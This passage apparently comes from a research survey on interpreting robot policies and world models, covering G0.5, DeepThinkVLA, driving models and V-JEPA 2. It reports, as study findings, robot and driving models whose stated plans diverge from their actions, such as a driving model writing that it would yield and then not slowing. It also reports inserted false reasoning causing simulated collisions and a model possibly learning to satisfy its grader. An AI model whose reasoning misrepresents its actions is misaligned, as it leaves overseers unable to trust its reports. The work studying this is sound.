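In GR00T, averaging across positions was harmless in the action module but harmful in the language model that reads the instruction. The researchers again replaced the instruction with filler and restored the missing information through an SAE. The robot completed the intended task in 88 of 100 episodes when the SAE processed each position separately, but in 10 of 100 when it processed only their average. An SAE can therefore preserve a robot's movements and still lose the instruction.

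## Galaxea G0.5: a robot whose written plan and arm movements diverge

If a lens built from words works on any robot policy, it should work on G0.5, which the robotics company Galaxea described in August 2026. Unlike π0.5 and GR00T, G0.5 writes its plan and its motor commands with the same weights, one token after another, so every word and every movement has a row in the same unembedding matrix. For a robot with two arms, the output might consist of:

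1. a plan, such as "Subtask: reach for the door handle with the right gripper",
2. an arm token, which selects the right arm,
3. eight action tokens for that arm, and
4. a second arm token and eight more action tokens, which refine the movement.

A decoder then turns the tokens into an action chunk of joint positions. Galaxea reports that writing a plan first makes G0.5 better at following instructions in complex tasks. The improvement could come from the extra computation, though, so it doesn't show that the arm follows the plan.

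### Swapping "left" and "right"

Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, tested this with the Jacobian lens, using one set of camera images and one instruction from each of 120 recorded tasks. In 75 cases, the instruction named one hand and G0.5 selected one arm. An arm reached for something (at least one joint moved more than 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees) in only 35 of these cases, and it was always the arm named in the instruction.

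They then made the kind of swap that had changed Claude's answer from "Soccer" to "Rugby". If c is the pair of numbers that gives the amounts of the lens's "left" and "right" directions in an activation, the edit replaces it with

c′ = c + α(swap(c) − c)

Suppose an activation contains 1 unit of "left" and 5 of "right". Setting α = 1 swaps the amounts, while α = 2 overshoots to 9 of "left" and −3 of "right". The researchers made this edit in layers 9 to 21, in both the prompt and the plan.

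With α = 1, the edit changed the stated side in 88% of the 51 plans that named one, while random edits of the same size changed at most 6%. However, it didn't redirect any of the 35 reaches to the other arm. It stopped 11 of them, compared with a median of 4 for random edits.

Changing the word in the instruction redirected only 10 of the 35 reaches (29%). Like the policies in the previous section, G0.5 often fails to follow a changed instruction, so even a lens edit that worked as well as changing the instruction would have redirected only about ten reaches. The difference between those ten and the lens edit's zero is unlikely to be chance, but with only 35 reaches, the lens edit's true rate could be as high as 10%.

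### Separate routes for words and movements

Six of G0.5's 24 layers use attention, which stores an entry for each earlier token and can look up any of them. The other 18 are recurrent and keep a fixed-size memory that they update with every token. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk forced G0.5 to write plan words and arm tokens for the other side, then replaced part of its memory of the prompt with the memory from a different instruction.

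| What the researchers changed | Other arm reached |
|---|---|
| Plan words | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Plan words and arm tokens | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Both, plus attention memory from the opposite instruction | 6 of 35 (17%) |
| Both, plus recurrent memory from a neutral instruction | 10 or 12 of 35 (29% or 34%) |
| Both, plus recurrent memory from the opposite instruction | 21 of 35 (60%) |

The neutral instructions referred to a "free" or "bare" hand instead of the left or right one. They had about half the effect of the opposite instruction, so part of the 60% probably comes from erasing the original instruction. Adding the lens edit to the forced tokens made no detectable difference.

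Activation patching also suggested that G0.5 produces words and movements through different pathways. The researchers copied the outputs of some layers from a run with the opposite instruction and measured how much of that instruction's effect on G0.5's output this reproduced.

| Layers copied | Side named in the plan | Action tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 15 | 44% | −1% |
| All 6 attention layers | 84% | 37% |
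| All 18 recurrent layers | 47% | 100% |

The percentages for the two kinds of layer add up to more than 100% because information can pass through both. The model also has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, which could have skewed the comparison. To control for this, the researchers swapped the memory of only six randomly chosen recurrent layers in a separate analysis of 221 public recordings. This reproduced 33% of the change in the action tokens, compared with 10% for the six attention layers.

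The choice of arm reaches the residual stream, but mostly along directions that the lens doesn't map to "left" or "right". When the researchers steered layer 18 along the part of the instruction's effect that the lens decodes, the set of moving arms changed in 1 of 36 cases. Steering along the rest of the effect changed it in 35 of 36, although this count includes cases where an arm simply stopped.

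In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had found a similar division in two models that only produce text. They gave each model the instruction "Answer only in French", then erased either its attention memory or its recurrent memory before asking a question. With only the attention memory, the model could name French as the requested language but greeted the user in English. With only the recurrent memory, it replied "Bonjour!" Erasing a memory puts the model in an unusual state, but the same division appeared when they combined intact memories from two different prompts.

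### How far the result extends

A model can have this division and still follow its own plan. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk tested Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a language model with G0.5's architecture but no robot training, on a text task. The model planned to move a marker left or right, then wrote the marker's positions as digits. When they forced the plan to name the wrong side, the digits followed the plan in 96% of 200 prompts. In a smaller test, swapping the lens directions changed the plan in all 100 prompts and which way the marker moved in 95.

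Robot training may have weakened the connection between plan and action, or controlling an arm may be a different kind of task. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because G0.5 itself could no longer do the text task.

The researchers studied one model and decoded single action chunks without running them on a robot. A real robot replans after each chunk, so an arm that stopped might have moved later. They also tested whether the lens can control the arm, but not whether it can predict the arm's movement. Without internal edits, the plan would often have been a good guide to that movement. But in the public recordings, the plan and the first arm token disagreed in 15 of the 164 runs without internal edits, always after the researchers had reversed the instruction.

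A lens fitted to actions might have done better than one fitted to text, but the ones the researchers fitted returned the same token at 67–100% of positions, because one number in the residual stream was large and negative everywhere. Setting that number to zero helped, but the researchers didn't repeat the swap with the repaired lens. They also fitted a lens to the recurrent memory. It ranked the side named in the prompt above the other side in 60 to 85 of 150 cases, about as often as guessing would. The contents of the recurrent memory are therefore still unreadable, even though it has the largest known effect on the arm.

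### Driving models that explain themselves

Many policies now write several sentences of reasoning before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chooses its action. On 200 examples, they compared versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted better trajectories even when an annotator judged its reasoning equally good or worse.

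To improve the reasoning, Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio. It checks whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the chosen manoeuvre and the trajectory agree with what comes before them. A driving model trained with the critic's scores passed every check in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for one trained only to predict trajectories. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and did the final evaluation, so the driving model may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini's criteria.

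In a harder test, the researchers added hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists to 66 images. The new model's reasoning and trajectory were both appropriate in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two images. In one image, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the reasoning causes the action, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could choose a trajectory without using its written reasoning and still write a matching explanation. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found this kind of problem in the driving model ORION. Its stated intentions agreed with its driving in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation. Inserting text that ORION had written while braking shortened its predicted path at 82% of steps. But inserting the same words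 in shuffled order shortened the path at 81% of steps, and repeating the word "depicts" had a stronger effect, so the text influenced the driving, but not through its meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its text less often, partly because the text still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl. But the text did affect the driving as expected. On an empty road, inserting reasoning about a stopped car left the vehicle 20 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. The text's influence also made the model vulnerable to bad reasoning. When the researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

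All these tests took place in a simulator that Alpamayo hadn't been trained on. Nguyen and colleagues expect that the unfamiliar images made the model rely more on text than it would on a real road.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, used a separate model, TRUST, to correct Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning. They trained TRUST to estimate, from the camera images and the text so far, how likely the finished reasoning was to be correct. If the estimate was low, TRUST shifted the choice of the next word towards more promising options. Another AI model judged 90% of the resulting reasoning correct, up from 76% without TRUST.

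TRUST reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% on the 300 clips where the uncorrected model had strayed furthest from the recorded route. Some improvement was likely in any second run, because these clips were selected for a bad first run. But choosing the best of four complete reasoning texts, which took about as long, left the collision rate at 15.3%. Across all 888 clips, TRUST reduced the rate only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

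### When editing the plan redirects a robot arm

Karnik and colleagues also applied TRUST to DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes new reasoning before each chunk of ten arm movements. The accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object rose from 69% to 90%, while its success rate hardly changed (78.9% before and 78.3% after). Without TRUST, when the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated only 9.0% of the time and moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining cases it barely moved, which may sometimes have been reasonable, since an arm may need more than ten movements to reach an object.

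In 100 episodes, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. These differences could be due to chance.

However, in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) redirected the same policy by editing its reasoning. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes for each combination in LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene.

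| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning reversed more than half of the drop in success caused by the wrong instruction. Some of that gain may come from removing the wrong reasoning, since Trinh and colleagues didn't test a wrong instruction with no reasoning. They had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, but it remained 38 points below normal. They also cite work by Zawalski and colleagues, in which rewriting a robot's reasoning after human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

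The two sets of results for DeepThinkVLA are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the policy could find the right object without its reasoning. In LIBERO's other three suites, where the policy can infer more of the task from the scene, Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success rates by only 3 to 6 percentage points. A test with 100 episodes would probably miss an effect that small. The reasoning seems to matter most when the policy can't infer the task from the instruction or the scene.

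### Reasoning in vectors and translating it afterwards

Writing out reasoning can take several seconds, which is too slow for many robots. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), developed at NVIDIA, replaces about 250 tokens of text with a few vectors, such as six. Together with other changes, this reduced the time per decision by up to 89.3% compared with earlier reasoning policies, but it also removes the text that a person could have checked.

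Huang and colleagues therefore train a verbaliser to turn the vectors z back into text. A teacher model first writes several pieces of reasoning for the same situation, and a reward based partly on the planned movement identifies the best (τ⁺) and the worst (τ⁻). The verbaliser and the policy then learn to minimise

loss = −log σ( β [ log p(τ⁺ | z)/p₀(τ⁺) − log p(τ⁻ | z)/p₀(τ⁻) ] )

Here p is the probability the verbaliser assigns to a text when it receives z, p₀ is the probability without z, σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss is small if z makes the good reasoning more likely and the bad reasoning less likely.

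The vectors must therefore contain enough information to distinguish good reasoning from bad, but the loss doesn't measure whether the action model uses that information. After the reasoning vectors, the policy computes a separate set of "spatial tokens", which encode a path for the gripper. The action model works from these tokens. The reasoning may influence that path, but the verbaliser could describe a sensible plan while the path depends on something else in the vectors or in the image.

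The verbaliser is also optional after training, and its text never goes back into the policy, so correcting a sentence, as Trinh and colleagues did with DeepThinkVLA, would have no effect on the robot. A researcher would instead have to edit the vectors and check whether the description and the movement changed together.

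## V-JEPA 2: testing a video model that predicts features, not pixels

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts. It predicts the vectors that an encoder would produce for those parts rather than their pixels, and nothing in the model turns the vectors back into a picture. Meta calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

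### Predicting vectors for the missing parts

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training in four steps:

1. They cut a video into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels that last two frames, and hide some of the blocks.
2. An encoder E turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A smaller network, the predictor P, uses these vectors to predict a vector for each hidden block.
4. A second copy of the encoder, Ē, processes the whole video and supplies the correct vectors.

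The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct vectors for the hidden blocks:

loss = ‖P(E(visible blocks)) − Ē(whole video)‖₁

An encoder that gave every video the same vector would make this loss zero. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 sets the second copy's weights to a slow-moving average of the first copy's, as DINOv2 does for its teacher, instead of training them on the loss.

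A model that predicts pixels has to account for details it can't predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Assran and colleagues built V-JEPA 2 without an image decoder so that the encoder could ignore such details and focus on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. The disadvantage is that people can't look at its predictions the way they can with world models that include a decoder.

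### Planning towards a goal image

To control a robot arm, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the vectors z for the current camera image, the gripper's position s and a proposed action a, and predicts the vectors for the next image. A person supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into z_goal. The planner then looks for the action that minimises

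distance = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁

It tries 800 random actions, keeps the ten with the smallest distances, samples new actions similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and plans again.

Suppose the goal's vector is (2, 5). The model predicts (1, 5) if the arm moves left and (2, 2) if it moves right. Their distances from the goal are 1 and 3, so the arm moves left. An observer can see that the predicted result of moving left is closer to the goal, but not whether the remaining difference of 1 comes from the cup, the gripper or the lighting.

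In two labs that weren't in the training data, a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of 20 attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a VLA fine-tuned on DROID, succeeded in 15% and 10%. However, people helped V-JEPA 2-AC by giving it two intermediate goal images for these tasks and trying several camera positions before settling on one that worked well.

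Assran and colleagues also plotted the distance for a range of possible movements in a simpler reaching task. The correct movement was 10 cm in one direction, but the distance was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm in that direction. A plot like this shows which movements the planner prefers but, like the action lens, doesn't show why. The goal image at least shows the result the robot is meant to achieve. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) replaces that image with a written instruction, from which a model predicts a series of target vectors that a person can't inspect directly.

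### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what infants expect by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they look. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test for the original V-JEPA. They defined surprise as the error in predicting what comes next:

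surprise = ‖P(E(frames so far)) − Ē(following frames)‖₁

For models that predict probabilities, researchers can instead measure surprise as the divergence between two distributions. The researchers tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos that were the same except for one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out again in only one. V-JEPA passed a pair if its average surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

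V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated videos, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real ones. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models did little better than untrained networks. The language models, however, had the different task of saying which video was impossible, and one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, lost points by declining to choose in 10–15% of cases.

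The averages combine very different results for different physical principles. A smaller V-JEPA was clearly better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had vanished or changed shape, but not at detecting that it had changed colour, passed through another object or failed to move when hit. The scores are also a best case, because the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy for each principle on the test videos. When they used the same number of frames throughout, the scores were lower but still above chance.

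Someone monitoring a robot would have no matching video for comparison. On IntPhys, average surprise was about 0.57 for videos in which an object impossibly appeared or vanished and 0.56 for possible ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The highest surprise within each video separated the groups better (0.61 and 0.58). But surprise also rises when a new object enters the scene, which is possible but hard to predict.

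*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted surprise frame by frame for several V-JEPA models. The curves for possible and impossible videos had very similar shapes, even when the models classified the pair correctly, so a little noise could change the result.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, therefore checked whether the extra error occurs at the place and time of the impossible event. They marked the blocks where the two videos of a pair differ and compared the result for those blocks with the result for the whole image. The results below are for one small V-JEPA, 10,000 steps into its training on videos from cameras worn by young children.

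| | Correct in the marked blocks | Wrong in the marked blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| Wrong overall | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The two measures disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model got the right answer because of errors somewhere other than the event. But this model scored below chance on both measures, so these figures are weak evidence about better models. The measures agreed on about 89% of pairs by the end of training, but they agreed just as often before it began, so agreement isn't evidence of understanding.

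Xu and Cai also tested a version of V-JEPA 2. In one IntPhys pair, its error in the marked blocks was higher for the possible video. They suggest this is because an object was moving there only in the possible video, and motion is harder to predict. If so, the error partly measures how much motion there is.

### Probing for actions and physical quantities

Surprise shows that something differed from the prediction, but not what the model had predicted. Probes can be more specific. Assran and colleagues trained probes on V-JEPA 2's final vectors to recognise what people were doing in videos. On a dataset where recognising the action depends on motion, the probes were 75.3% accurate, compared with 50.7% for probes on DINOv2. These probes have four transformer layers, so they can do a lot of computation themselves, unlike the 160-number probes for Sokoban. But the DINOv2 probes were the same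 kind, so the gap suggests that V-JEPA 2's vectors contain more usable information about motion.

Another probe translated V-JEPA 2's predictions into words. Given a clip of people cooking, V-JEPA 2 predicted vectors for one second after the clip ended, and the probe used these to name the next action. The correct action was among the probe's top five answers 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. For one clip, the top answer was "wash sink", which was correct. But the probe also received the vectors for the clip itself, so it may have inferred the next action from the present scene instead of from V-JEPA 2's prediction. It can also only choose from labels in its training data.

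For a robot, physical quantities such as position and velocity matter more. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, looked for them in LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that trains its encoder and its action-conditioned predictor together. In a simulation of an arm moving a cube, a linear probe's estimates of how far the gripper was open correlated at 0.93 with the true values. For the gripper's rotation, the correlation was at most 0.11, even with a nonlinear probe. For the speed at which the gripper opened or closed, estimated from the vectors for two consecutive images, the correlation was 0.44.

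LeWorldModel can apparently learn to predict its own vectors without encoding the gripper's rotation in a form these probes can recover. DINOv2, which was never trained on actions, did better on rotation (0.51) but worse on gripper speed (0.20). Yan and colleagues probed only the final vector for each image, so their results don't show whether an earlier layer encoded the rotation.

### Sorting vectors into symbols

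Researchers must choose in advance which quantity a probe will predict. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tried to avoid this by sorting V-JEPA 2's vectors into eight numbered groups. A small network learns a reference vector for each group, and each block of a video goes into the group whose reference vector is closest. Liu argues that any connection between the groups and actions must come from V-JEPA 2, because V-JEPA 2 stays frozen and the sorting uses no labels.

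The experiment used 48 videos of five activities and compared the activities in pairs. Symbol 5 was the most common symbol in every activity. It was the main symbol in nearly all archery videos and in about 90% of bowling videos, with symbol 4 in the rest. Each activity had only nine or ten videos, so the difference between archery and bowling is probably one video. The clearest contrast was between archery and marching, where about 30% of videos had a different main symbol. With ten videos in each group, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

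Liu nevertheless reports p-values below 0.001, but calculates them as if the 1,568 blocks in a video were independent observations, which Liu acknowledges they aren't. An earlier version of the method, which averaged the blocks in each frame, found no significant difference between archery and bowling. The activities also differ in their surroundings, with the archers outdoors and the bowlers indoors. Liu interprets the shared symbol as evidence that V-JEPA 2 has learned physics common to all the activities, but having only eight symbols could produce the same result. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that the symbols correspond to physical concepts. Even if symbol 5 were reliable, researchers would still have to work out what it represents.

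### Adding an image decoder afterwards

To make pictures of V-JEPA 2's predictions, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a separate decoder on DROID to reconstruct each video frame from the encoder's vectors, minimising squared pixel error. They then applied the decoder to the vectors that V-JEPA 2-AC predicted for a sequence of actions.

In the resulting pictures, the arm moved while the shelf behind it stayed in place. By the last frame, the cup was slightly lower than in the real video, an error that had built up over several predictions. The researchers also gave the model the same movements with the gripper closed and with it open. With the gripper open, the cup in the pictures stayed where it was.

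Liu objects to decoders in general because they learn from their own training data, so a good picture may come more from the decoder than from the model. This decoder was trained on many images of robot arms, and it could draw a normal-looking gripper from a vector that contained only the gripper's rough position. Unlike the diffusion models that researchers used with CLIP, it has no random component, so it is less likely to add sharp details that the vector doesn't contain. Missing details are also ambiguous. Assran and colleagues attribute the blurry backgrounds partly to the decoder's limited capacity, but the encoder may also have discarded some of the detail.

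The gripper comparison is more convincing than any single picture because the same decoder produced both sequences, so the cup's different behaviour must have started with a difference in the predicted vectors, although the decoder may have exaggerated it. But the planner compares vectors and never uses these pictures, so two predictions whose pictures look identical to a person could be at different distances from the goal.

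### When prediction recovers the true causes

A model could predict well while storing the state of the world in a form that is hard to separate into parts. Suppose the gripper is 3 cm above the table and the cup is 1 cm above it. One encoder stores (3, 1), and another stores the sum and the difference, (4, 2). Both vectors contain the same information and allow the same predictions. A probe can recover the gripper's height from the second vector by adding the two numbers and halving the result. But someone who increases the first number to raise the gripper will also raise the cup.

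Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, proved in September that under certain conditions a JEPA has to separate such variables. They assume that the world has d variables, that each one changes according to its own rule, and that the action can alter these rules. Their training objective is

loss = −log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − λ H(z_t)

The first term rewards accurate prediction of the next vector z_t from the previous vector and the action. The second rewards high entropy H, meaning that the vectors are spread out, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away. With λ > 1, an encoder that minimises this loss satisfies

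zᵢ = rᵢ(s_π(i))

Each learned number zᵢ then depends on exactly one true variable s, though the order π may differ and a reversible function rᵢ may change the scale.

The proof requires the image to determine the true state completely. For d variables, it also requires at least 2d + 1 actions that affect the variables in sufficiently different ways, so five variables need 11 actions. If every action raised the gripper and the cup together, training might not lead the model to store their heights separately.

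Simulations agreed with the theory. The researchers matched each learned number with a true variable and averaged the correlations. The average rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty, and fell to 0.53 when they hid part of the observations. In a simulated robot task, a nonlinear decoder recovered almost the entire state from PLDM, an existing JEPA (R² = 0.989), but the average correlation for its individual numbers was only 0.485. A probe can therefore be accurate even when the learned numbers thoroughly mix the true variables.

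The theorem doesn't cover V-JEPA 2, because the model has a different loss and its encoder learned without actions. V-JEPA 2-AC added actions only after the encoder was frozen. A camera in a kitchen would also violate the first condition whenever a cupboard was closed. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't establish what each variable represents, so a researcher would still need labels or experiments to find out which number is the cup's height.

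### Training vectors to match the robot's measurements

Robots record their own joint angles and gripper position, and some researchers use these measurements to shape the vectors directly. Yan and colleagues added two small networks to LeWorldModel during training. One predicts the robot's measured state from a single vector, and the other predicts the change in joint angles from a pair of vectors:

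loss = JEPA loss + 0.1 × (error in state + error in change)

This raised the linear probe's correlation for the gripper's rotation from near zero to 0.94, which is hardly surprising because the training had rewarded the encoder for making rotation easy to predict. The correlation for the gripper's speed also rose, from 0.44 to 0.69. Speed wasn't a training target, but position was, and the change in position from one image to the next gives the speed.

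Better planning might be a sign that the benefit goes beyond the chosen variables. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a JEPA that also learns to infer which action connects two consecutive vectors, and trained it to predict the measured physical state as well.

| Simulated task | Success with action training | Success with action and state training |
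|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 94% | 100% |
| Reaching with a two-part arm | 63% | 85% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 83% | 98% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 85% | 87% |

State training helped in all four tasks, but planning can also improve without it, so a model that plans better is not necessarily easier to interpret. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to recover the action from the difference between two vectors, without measurements of the physical state. The model succeeded at the cube task 79% of the time, compared with 64% for LeWorldModel in the same study.

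Reading the arm's current position from a vector is also of little use in itself, because the robot's sensors already report it. Knowing where the model expects the arm to be after an action would be more useful. Yan and colleagues discard their two extra networks after training, but someone could keep them and apply them to predicted vectors, if the networks still worked on predictions.

The rest of the vector would remain unexplained. The planner in the four-task study compares all 192 numbers in a predicted vector with those for the goal, and the measured quantities may account for only a small part of the distance. If the gripper's rotation contributed 1 to the distance and an unnamed property contributed 10, a probe could read the rotation perfectly while the other property determined the robot's choice. To test whether the rotation affects that choice, researchers could edit the goal's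 vector so that the probe reads a different rotation, then check whether the planner turns the gripper to match.

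## DreamerV3 and video-generating world models: looking at predicted frames

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a world model, then practises inside it. It has a built-in image decoder, whereas researchers had to add one to V-JEPA 2, so a person can watch the practice as video. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed curriculum.

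### How Dreamer predicts the future

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state has two parts, a memory h and a code z. The memory is deterministic, while the model samples the code at random because it can't fully predict the next image. Each time step has four stages:

1. The memory takes in the previous code and action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. A transition network predicts the new code from the memory alone: p(z_t | h_t).
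3. An encoder infers the code from the memory and the new image x_t: q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
4. Small networks called heads turn h_t and z_t into an image, an expected reward and the probability that the episode continues. An actor network uses the same two inputs to choose an action.

To imagine a future, the model skips the third stage and samples a code from its own prediction. The image head then turns each imagined state into a frame of the film. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images of a maze and a list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames.

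Dreamer's decoded images are better evidence about its latent state than V-JEPA 2's were, because training shapes the state so that the image head can reconstruct the input from it. V-JEPA 2's decoder was trained only after the encoder was frozen. Dreamer's performance also depended more on this image reconstruction loss than on the reward and value losses, though *MuDreamer* (2024) describes a variant without it.

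However, Dreamer uses imagined futures only for training. When the agent is running, the actor chooses each action directly from the current state. A video decoded at that point is therefore a forecast of what the actor would do, not a plan it used to choose its actions. The video could still give useful warning, but an observer would need to watch several versions because the codes are sampled at random.

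### Measuring surprise

Dreamer produces two distributions for each code, one before it receives the image (p) and one after (q). Their Kullback–Leibler divergence measures surprise:

surprise = Σᵢ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose a code has three possible values, which stand for a ball moving up, straight ahead or down.

| Before the image (up, straight, down) | After the image | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
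| 70%, 20%, 10% | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.04 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 80% | 1.40 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.46 |

The ball moves down in both of the last two rows, but surprise is three times as high when the model had confidently predicted something else. This is an advantage over V-JEPA's prediction error, which can rise just because a scene is hard to predict. An observer can also decode a picture from each distribution and compare the pictures to see what was unexpected.

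The measure cannot detect surprise at an event that the encoder leaves out of its code. Dreamer's training also adjusts the encoder to produce more predictable codes, which it can do by omitting details that are hard to predict, though the image loss discourages this. Small values may mean little as well, because training does not penalize any divergence below 1.

### What the actor uses

Anyone can inspect predicted frames without training a probe or naming a feature, but Dreamer's actor receives the latent state, not the frames. Suppose a kitchen robot's latent state has three numbers: the mug's position, the arm's position, and whether the kettle has just boiled. The states (2, 5, 0) and (2, 5, 1) may decode to identical images, since an opaque kettle hides the boiling water, yet the actor may slow the arm only in the second. The image head may also garble the writing on the mug without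 affecting the arm.

The other heads can help detect such omissions. If two futures look the same but have very different predicted rewards, something the frames don't show must account for the difference. The reward is only a number, though, so it doesn't identify the cause.

Some world models may not contain enough information to draw a picture. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system for board games and Atari, learns to predict only the reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (which moves to prefer). Two situations for which all three are the same can share a latent state. If a robot earns rewards only for delivering cups, a model trained this way could use the same state for an empty corridor and one with a sleeping cat, provided the cat doesn't affect the delivery, and no decoder or probe could then tell from that state whether the cat was there.

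In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues that discarding such details can help, because redrawing the whole image may use up capacity that the agent needs for choosing actions. But DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation. This shows that an agent can perform well with a state that can be decoded into images, though the two systems differ in too many ways to show that predicting images helped.

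### Frames that fail under a different player

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested how far predicted frames can be trusted. They trained DreamerV3 and four other agents on Pong, froze their world models, and let a separately trained policy play inside the generated frames. The frames looked consistent when the agents' own policies played, but with the separate policy, the ball vanished from DreamerV3's frames and a paddle vanished from DIAMOND's. In STORM's frames, the paddle didn't respond properly to commands.

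The researchers also trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, then tested it in the real game. Scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. For each of the four agents tested, new policies did worse than the originals in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

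Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model only needs to be accurate near the situations its own agent encounters, because new experience keeps correcting it. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus didn't, so this can't be the whole explanation. A new policy may also learn to exploit errors in a frozen model.

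The results suggest that decoded frames are a more reliable guide to what the agent usually does than to what would happen if a person took over the controls. They also show that an agent can play well even if its model generates impossible game frames outside its usual play.

The image loss may cause the ball to vanish. A ball that covers 4 of 4,096 pixels contributes at most 0.1% of the possible error, so a model can nearly minimise the loss without drawing it. Lu and colleagues added a second loss for the pixels around the ball, and policies trained on the generated images then scored 6 to 12 points higher for every model except STORM. They used the same scores to choose the strength of this loss, which probably exaggerates the gain, and all the policies still scored far below 21. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters.

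Pong is a simple game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) write in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that earlier world models couldn't accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments. They developed Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, to try to solve this problem.

### Positions that a probe can read but not change

Researchers can look for an object such as a ball in a model's latent state as well as in its predicted frames. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on two Atari world models, DIAMOND and IRIS, and recovered the positions of objects. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions correspondingly, which suggests that the models use this information.

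This doesn't always work. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained small transformers on two kinds of environment whose true state they could edit. One was the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's pieces. The other, Rayworld, contains two moving discs, which the model receives only as a strip of 128 pixels. The researchers changed one piece's colour or one disc's position in the true state, made the matching edit inside the model, and measured how close its next prediction came to the correct new one:

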